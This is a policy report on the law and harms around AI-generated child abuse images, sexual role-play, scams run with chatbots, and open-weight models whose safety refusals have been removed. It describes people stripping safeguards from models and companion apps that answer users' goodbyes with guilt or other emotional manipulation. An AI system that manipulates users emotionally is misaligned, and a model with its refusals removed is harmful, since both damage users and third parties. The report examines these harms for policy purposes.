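Obscenity is a separate legal category that doesn't require a victim. Sexual material is obscene if it appeals to a "prurient interest" (an unhealthy interest in sex) by community standards, presents sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. This test applies to words as well as pictures. The government can ban the sale of obscene material, but in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court held that it cannot punish someone merely for possessing it at home.

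Computer-generated images of children who don't exist fall between these rules. In 1996 Congress banned images that appeared to show minors in sexual conduct. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress replaced it in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, which applies even if the minor does not exist. The table gives a rough summary of the resulting federal law.

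| Material | Making or sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a real child | A crime | A crime |
| Obscene image of an invented child | A crime | Constitutionally protected, according to one appeals court |
| Sexual image of an invented child that is not obscene | Constitutionally protected | Constitutionally protected |
| Obscene text | Sharing it can be a crime | Constitutionally protected |

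A sexual image made by altering an innocent photograph of a real child is closer to the first row. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that such images affect real children's interests, but did not decide whether the Constitution protects the images. According to *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), most federal cases involving AI have been of this kind. A fake nude of a 15-year-old classmate would also belong in this category.

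### The Anderegg ruling and its appeal

A case that tested the second row began in October 2023, when Meta reported an Instagram account for sending apparently AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Prosecutors say he used Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of young children, though they concede that none depicts a real child. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending obscene material to someone under 16.

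In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge but kept the other three, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026). The court was uneasy about applying decisions that predate modern image generators, but held that only the Supreme Court could change them.

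The government had four arguments for banning possession of synthetic abuse images: offenders could use them to groom children, they could make abuse seem normal, a ban would shrink the market for real abuse material, and synthetic images make it harder to prosecute people for real ones. The Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002 but left room for a ban if the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and abuse. The appeals court found that the government had repeated its old arguments instead of offering new evidence, and the court described the research it had looked at as inconclusive.

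The fourth argument has become stronger since 2002, because investigators now struggle to tell the best synthetic images from photographs. *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a commentary from Britain's Youth Justice Legal Centre (YJLC), reports that some defendants now claim that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated. The argument doesn't apply to written fiction, because nobody will mistake a role-play for a recording of abuse, and police don't need to search for the child in it.

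Two of the three appeals judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for more guidance. Calvert (2026) also argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Court needs to clarify the law. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2002 that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that an image shows a real child, and that the government might then have a compelling reason to regulate some lawful material.

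The ruling gives only limited protection to people who run models at home, because almost anyone who possesses an obscene image of a child that they generated has also produced it. Anderegg still faces a production charge for images he allegedly made on his own laptop. Pfefferkorn points out that people can therefore still be prosecuted for making such images at home, even with a model that never connects to a company's servers.

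Other courts have also been less protective. According to the Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*, a federal court in Ohio rejected a constitutional challenge to charges of receiving and possessing obscene AI images, and a jury convicted the defendant. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* describes a 2008 appeal by Dwight Whorley, who had received obscene cartoons of minors on a computer. The court upheld the charge because the right to possess obscene material at home doesn't include a right to receive it.

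The 2003 law applies only to visual depictions, which include drawings but not writing. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to review a conviction for possessing a hand-drawn cartoon with intent to distribute it.

Sexual role-play in text therefore falls under general obscenity law. Someone who keeps a transcript at home would have at least as good a claim to protection as Anderegg, since the right to possess obscene material began with films and explicitly extends to books. The *Whorley* decision suggests that a hosted service might differ from a private model, because only the hosted service sends the text to the user over the internet, which a prosecutor might treat as receipt. The *Anderegg* opinion does not address this question.

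### Countries that punish possession or written material

In Britain, AI images of child sexual abuse are illegal even if the child is invented, and IWF notes that this applies regardless of how realistic they look or how someone made them. Possession at home is a crime, so a person in Wales could go to prison for keeping an obscene picture of an invented child, whereas federal prosecutors in Wisconsin cannot at present charge someone merely for keeping the same picture at home.

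Many people don't know that AI abuse images are illegal. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of British adults either thought they were legal or were unsure. YJLC warns that children may also use nudification apps without realising that the app or the picture is unlawful, and suggests that diversion from prosecution will often be appropriate. The victim is harmed regardless of what the child who made the picture knew, but that knowledge may affect how the child should be dealt with.

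Some countries also criminalise sexual fiction about children. Canada's Criminal Code treats writing as child abuse material if its dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of unlawful sexual activity with someone under 18. Australia's federal definition of child abuse material also includes descriptions. In both countries, a text-only sexual role-play about an invented child can be a crime.

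Canada's Supreme Court made an exception in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) for written works, such as diaries and private stories, that a person creates alone and keeps solely for personal use. A role-play with a model is harder to classify because the model writes half of it. A court could treat the model as a writing tool, like a word processor, or decide that the user did not create the text alone.

Laws on practical text usually punish what someone does with it. Someone who sends a deceptive letter for gain commits fraud whether the letter came from an altered model, an ordinary chatbot or a template. But Britain also makes it a crime just to possess some dangerous instructions. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it is an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, a document likely to be useful to a terrorist. The Serious Crime Act 2015 bans possession of any item containing advice on sexually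 abusing children.

The second offence did not originally cover guidance on making AI abuse images, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends it to such guidance. According to the government's factsheet, the IWF found guides of this kind in 2023, including one on using existing abuse images to make new ones. The wording "any item" could also include a saved answer from a chatbot, so a user who asked a model for this advice and kept its reply might commit the offence without contacting a child. The law applies equally to an answer from the original model, though that model might have refused to give one.

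### Laws against the tools themselves

Some newer laws cover image tools, so police can act before anyone has made a picture. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence in Britain to make, adapt, possess or supply something designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition includes programs, electronic files and services, so it covers both small add-on models trained on a particular child and complete websites.

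A person who received such a tool without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. So does someone who had no reason to suspect what it was. Internet companies that store users' files are not liable if they did not know about the tool and promptly removed it or blocked access to it once they found out. A site that hosts models would therefore have to act on a credible warning, but the offence doesn't require it to check every file in advance.

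It is unclear when the offence will take effect, or whether it already has. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (Kingsley Napley, 2026) gave 29 June as the date it would take effect. YJLC gave the same date for the offence of possessing these models. But on 25 August the official text still marked the offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The website warns that its texts can be out of date, so the label is good but not conclusive evidence that the offence had not started by then.

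The offence would probably not apply to most uncensored language models. Someone who removes a model's refusals so that it will write any kind of text has not adapted it for creating abuse images, and a written story is not an image under the Act. The offence might apply to a language model trained to write descriptions for an abuse-image generator, because the Act also covers tools for "facilitating the creation" of such images. The government says the offence will not criminalise ordinary AI developers.

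*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) creates a separate offence of making or supplying nudification tools, which it calls "purported intimate image generators". This matters for adult victims because the offence on child abuse images does not protect them.

An EU ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The EU was separately negotiating a new directive on child sexual abuse when the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) published its 2026 report. One proposal would make it a crime to create, possess or distribute AI models designed to produce abuse images. The IWF also notes that no US federal law explicitly criminalises such models.

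Banning a tool works best when it has one obvious purpose. A website that undresses people in photographs has few innocent uses, so banning it does little harm. A language model without refusals can write scam letters, war novels and security tests. Banning it because of the scams would also take it away from novelists, while fraudsters could go back to ordinary chatbots.

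## Who bears the harms

The best-documented harms fall on girls shown in fake sexual images, older people who lose their savings to scams, and workers held in the compounds that run some of those scams. The figures for these groups rarely include which model was used, so they measure AI-assisted abuse in general rather than the harm added by removing refusals. People harmed through an altered model have fewer ways to get help or compensation than people harmed through a large hosted service.

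### People shown in sexual images

Of the illegal AI-generated images that analysts assessed in 2025, 97% showed girls, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The percentage covers only images in which analysts recorded the child's sex, and the IWF reports 99% for 2024. It is a share of images, so a girl whose likeness appears in thousands of them is counted thousands of times. The IWF also notes that teenage boys are particular targets for sexual extortion, and that younger boys appear more often than girls in commercially produced abuse material.

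Surveys give a better idea of how many children are affected. The IWF cites a study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol in which at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries, a number presumably scaled up from a sample, reported that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries this was one child in 25. The figure leaves out children who never learned of the pictures.

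Many more girls fear such pictures than know of one, so the tools also restrict girls whom nobody has yet targeted. In a 2024 survey by Girlguiding, a British youth organisation, 59% of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 worried that someone might use AI to fake images of them or impersonate them. The UK Safer Internet Centre found in 2026 that 60% of young people worried about inappropriate AI images of themselves. Neither survey covers women over 21, though adults are targets too. The Children's Commissioner for England reported that some girls post less online to protect themselves, and compared this to avoiding a walk home alone at night.

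People whose pictures circulate may take little comfort in knowing that the body is fake. A girl whose classmates made nude images of her when she was 14 said the images carried "the same shame and the same guilt as a real photo".

The people who make sexual deepfakes are often young, like their victims. In South Korea in 2024, networks on Telegram spread thousands of sexual deepfakes of people at more than 200 schools and universities and in the military. According to the IWF, 92% of the victims were in their teens or twenties, and more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research in which adolescents gave curiosity, peer pressure, arousal and revenge as reasons for making such images.

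Survivors of earlier abuse are harmed differently, because AI adds new images to those already circulating. Two-thirds of survivors in the 2017 Canadian survey named the endless circulation of their images as a central source of trauma. It is not yet clear whether the new images cause a distinct kind of trauma, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that fabricated scenes could distort survivors' memories of the abuse. A survivor who wants to tell people that a picture is fake may also have to reveal that real ones exist.

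Mara Wilson, who starred in the film *Matilda* as a child, has described being a victim of AI-generated abuse images as "losing control of one's own narrative". Public photographs of her as a child actor were enough to make the images, so nobody had to abuse her in person to produce them.

Nearly all these injuries come from image tools that never had refusals, so the 97% figure is not an estimate of who is harmed by altered language models. Sexual text may be similarly skewed, since most of the underage characters that Graphika counted on Chub AI were girls. But those characters may be invented, so the count does not measure how many people were injured.

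### Fraud victims

People reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, according to the center's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud caused almost 85% of the losses. The averages in the table are losses divided by complaints.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
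| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People aged 60 and over accounted for about 37% of total losses, or about 46% of the losses for which the complainant gave an age. More than 12,000 of them lost over $100,000 each. Older people tend to have more savings to lose, so these figures don't show that they are easier to fool. CyberScoop points out that the figures cover only crimes reported to the FBI, and many victims never report them.

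The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints, with losses of $893 million, as related to AI. The label covers any complaint that refers to AI, so it includes people who lost money on a fake AI trading program even if the fraudster never used a model, and it misses people deceived by a chatbot unless they suspected it and said so. The figures for older people have no equivalent label for 2023 or 2024, so they don't show a trend.

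The FBI believes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, or about 7%, and for 2% of losses to romance scams. These shares look low, because Gressel and colleagues concluded from interviews with insiders that scam organisations already use language models widely. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion, largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. If most of these groups use language models, then models were used in much of that fraud. But the workers interviewed described using ChatGPT, so a higher, more accurate figure for losses involving AI would not necessarily mean that altered models caused more harm.

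Older people filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. Investment scams dominate the AI-related losses, which probably explains much of this.

Financial loss is a poor measure of some injuries. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. Victims under 20 lost an average of about $115, and those over 60 about $2,400. Yet Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research linking sexual extortion to self-harm and suicide in some cases involving minors. Most of the sextortion reports probably have nothing to do with AI. In the FBI's broader category of extortion, people mentioned AI in only 1,764 of 89,129 complaints.

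Victims of investment fraud who try to get their money back may lose more. The FBI warns of recovery scams, in which criminals contact victims and charge them for help that never comes. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators of romance-baiting scams are caught.

### Workers in scam compounds

The person typing the scam messages may also be a victim. At least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia, according to estimates that the UN human rights office considers credible. Some came willingly, but the office found that traffickers have brought in victims from at least 66 countries, often by promising them ordinary jobs (Mishra, 2026, *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres*).

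Managers of scam compounds take workers' passports and set targets that few can meet. Every victim the UN office interviewed described suffering or witnessing mistreatment severe enough to amount to torture. One Thai worker had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound. Others worked up to 19 hours a day. Managers also invent debts to keep people from leaving, and one insider told Gressel and colleagues about a charge for "breathing seaside air".

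Scam networks have used ordinary chatbots in this system. OpenAI found that the network in Poipet used ChatGPT to write adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. Its members also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) carries a Reuters interview with a Kenyan man who says a gang abducted him and held him in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar. He worked in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans.

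A model has little reason to refuse to write a job advert or a list of salary deductions, so removing refusals would give gangs little extra help with either. Cheaper and more capable models could matter more. If they replaced forced labour, gangs might traffic fewer people but defraud more, and police would have no compound to raid if the operation were fully automated. Gangs could also keep the workers and use models to raise the workers' targets.

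People forced to run scams can still face harm after they are freed. A raid on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in February 2025 freed about 7,000 people, but Mishra reports that many survivors face detention, visa fines or prosecution for the scams they were forced to run. The UN office wants countries to pass laws against punishing trafficking victims for such crimes. After Cambodia closed many operations, aid workers said former workers were stranded there with few options. The trafficking consultant Mark Taylor warns in OPB's *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (2026) that tens of thousands of migrants are at risk of being trafficked again.

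### Children and isolated adults as users

In 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from talking to its chatbots, after several lawsuits alleged serious harm. One came from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had taken his own life, and the parties have since settled it. Teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and small developers went there to recruit them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) quotes one of these developers, Dennis Colley, who said the core users of his site were "16 to 25, give or take". Many such sites check age only with a tickbox.

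The clearest link between these teenagers and altered models is another site, OpenCharacter, which let users connect models they chose, including ones with their safeguards removed. Its developer, Minh Luong, said that most chats were romantic or sexual and that users tended to be young. However, he collected no data on their ages, and the Bureau does not say how many users connected an altered model or identify a child harmed by one.

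Refusals could matter on these sites. One character the Bureau found was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". A model with working refusals might stop playing that role if a user seemed to be in danger, while an altered model would be more likely to continue.

Other risks come from how companies design the apps. Julian De Freitas, a professor at Harvard Business School, analysed 1,200 exchanges in which users of six popular companion apps said goodbye. The apps responded with guilt or another form of emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time, and a follow-up study found that such replies could increase engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A model with its refusals intact can also do this, because these exchanges don't include a request it would refuse.

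There is less evidence about isolated adults. In a 2025 survey by the Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation, 17% of people aged 18 to 24 said they had felt dependent on an AI companion. Loneliness may lead people to these apps, so a link between heavy use and isolation wouldn't show which came first. On OpenCharacter, the average user spent about 30 minutes a day, and the top 1% spent three to four hours.

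Users also give up more privacy than they realise. Noé Campo, who runs the site Seewa AI from his flat in Paris, told users that their conversations were encrypted, but he could read all of them. About a third of the photos they uploaded were tagged as intimate. A data theft from such a site could expose users much as the Muah.AI breach did.

Character.AI's ban may have protected teenagers who gave up on chatbots and endangered those who moved to sites with weaker safeguards, but nobody has counted either group. Cristina López G, who co-wrote Graphika's study, told the Bureau that some users teach each other to build chatbots without any safeguards, which no company's age limit can prevent.

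### Groups targeted by hate

Hateful text can hurt the people it targets when they read it, and it can encourage others to harass or attack them. How much of this text comes from altered models is unknown. The test of HitlerGPT showed that the chatbot would produce hateful text on request, but it did not show that anyone in a targeted group had seen any.

Among complaints that mention AI, the FBI counted 763 about harassment or stalking and 95 about threats of violence, but it does not separate out those motivated by hate. A Jewish or Muslim family that receives abuse from many strangers also can't tell which messages a model wrote.

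Members of these groups have few legal options of their own. In Britain and the United States, a member of a large group usually can't sue for defamation over an insult to the whole group. Some countries criminalize hate speech, but the authorities decide whether to act. A hateful message addressed to a named person is easier to challenge, because that person can show a specific injury.

### Analysts and police

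People have to look at abuse images to classify them. IWF analysts have spent years finding and removing pictures of particular children, and some now see AI images of the same children in worse scenes than those in the real pictures. At small companies, whoever is available does similar work. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania, told the Bureau that he and his wife read the conversations the app flags.

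Police must also decide whether the child in a picture is real. Suppose a seized computer holds 1,000 synthetic images and ten photographs of a child whom someone is still abusing. At ten minutes per image, one investigator would need more than four working weeks to check them all. If the investigator wrongly dismisses the photographs as synthetic, nobody looks for the child. Police may also mistake a synthetic image for a photograph and search for a child who does not exist.

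Labels would help, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that companies don't always say whether an image they report is AI-generated. They may lack the evidence, or fear that a wrong label would leave a child in danger. That caution is reasonable, but it leaves hotlines and police to work out which images are AI-generated.

Gaps in the law can also make investigations harder. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, supported an operation across 19 countries against a group that shared entirely AI-generated abuse material. The operation led to 25 arrests and identified 273 suspects, but Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation exceptionally hard. Defendants may also claim that genuine recordings are AI-generated, although the IWF says such arguments are still limited.

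These burdens come mainly from image generators, but an altered language model can create a smaller one of the same kind. If police find a saved role-play about the abuse of a named girl, they have to find out whether she exists and whether the user has ever been near her.

### Why people who gained nothing pay

Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction a negative externality. The person who removes a model's refusals may gain a reputation, the app's operator gains subscribers, and the user gets the text. A woman depicted in one of the stories can be harmed even though she had no part in the exchange and could not refuse.

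Developers have little financial reason to prevent these harms unless someone makes them pay for the damage. Suppose an app earns $100 a month, roughly what Seewa AI was making, and good moderation would cost $1,000. Even if the moderation prevented $10,000 of harm to other people, the operator would lose money by paying for it. Fancsiki told the Bureau that stronger age checks would drive users away, so a careful operator may also lose customers to a careless one.

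Lawsuits, fines and bad publicity can change this calculation for a large company, but they have much less effect on an anonymous person who uploads an altered model for free. The same model may benefit a novelist, but that does not compensate the woman in the stories.

### One person's options along the chain

Suppose a teacher finds sexual stories about herself on a public forum that give her real name and school. A user wrote them with an app that runs on an altered open-weight model. The table outlines her options, which would vary by country.

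| Who | Can she identify them? | What could they delete? | Could she sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Yes, if she learns which model it was | Its own official copy | Difficult, since someone else removed the safeguards |
| Remover of refusals | Often only by a username | Their own upload | Only if she can find them and link their version to the stories |
| Redistributor | Often only by a username | Their own copies | Even harder, since they only passed the model on |
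| Hosting site | Yes | The model's page and copies on the site | Difficult, since the site did not write or publish the stories |
| App operator | Sometimes | The account and any stored chats | Possibly, but the operator may have no money |
| User | If she knows them or records lead to them | The posts and private copies | Her strongest case |

She first has to find out which model wrote the stories, and the text won't reliably show this. Unless the user or the app's records identify the model, she can't trace the stories to its developer or to the person who altered it.

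Even if the teacher identified the developer, it could answer that it had trained the model to refuse and that a stranger had removed the refusals. Sam Geisler, a US lawyer, argued to the Bureau that companion chatbots should be treated as products, with makers liable for foreseeable harm. The teacher could argue that a developer who publishes weights can foresee that people will remove the refusals. A court might still hold the people who removed the refusals and exploited the result responsible, rather than the developer.

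Deleting the altered model would do little for her, because it contains nothing specific to her, the stories would stay on the forum, and other copies of the model would remain. Deletion would do more for a survivor whose likeness offenders have built into an image model, because that model was made to depict her.

The hosting site is easy to find and can take a model down. But a general-purpose model may not break the site's rules just because one user used it to write about the teacher. US law also gives websites broad protection from liability for what their users post, though it is unclear how far this extends to AI models.

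The app's operator may be her best source of evidence. Campo and Luong could both read their users' chats, which puts users at risk but might let an operator like them confirm who wrote the stories. But Luong has sold OpenCharacter to an undisclosed buyer, and a site that earns $100 a month could not pay much compensation.

That leaves the user, who chose to write about her and publish the result. If he is a former partner or a pupil, she may recognise him from details in the stories and be able to go to the police or a civil court. If he is a stranger, she may need a court order to get the forum's records. If he had run the model at home, there would be no app operator to ask, and the forum might hold the only record of him. Laws against fake intimate images probably wouldn't help her, because nobody made an image.

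A scam victim would have even less chance of succeeding in a claim against the user. The person who wrote the messages may be abroad under a false name, or may be held captive in a compound and have no money. A bank that can stop or reverse the payment is likely to help the victim more than anyone in the chain would.

### The same complaint against a hosted service

If the teacher's stories had come from ChatGPT, one company, OpenAI, would have trained the model, run it and held the account records. She could have sent OpenAI the text and asked it to find the account, close it and keep the chats as evidence. OpenAI was able to ban the Poipet network's accounts for this reason, after WhatsApp tipped it off.

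She would also have a defendant with money. Matthew Bergman, a US lawyer, told the Bureau that his firm represents about 50 clients over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. Pressure on one company can also protect other people, as when Character.AI restricted teenagers' use after the lawsuits. But the settlement in the 14-year-old's case did not establish that the company was liable. A suit against whoever removed a model's refusals would not change the copies on other people's computers.

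A company can still refuse to hand over chat records, as OpenAI did when British Columbia's government asked for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's history. Someone with less money than a government may find it harder to get them. The teacher would also need to know which service the user had chosen, and the user could have copied the stories to the forum without naming it.

Regulators can help with only some complaints. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the Bureau that Britain's Online Safety Act was "not created to cover AI systems". A chatbot that shows pornography to a child may fall within Ofcom's powers, but a manipulative or addictive design is not in itself illegal.

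These advantages depend on the company's size as well as on hosting. Seewa AI is a hosted service, but one man runs it from a flat, and a user in another country might struggle to sue him or collect any money. Even if a large company closed the account of the man who wrote about the teacher, he could download an altered model and continue at home, and she would have nothing to report if he kept the new stories to himself.
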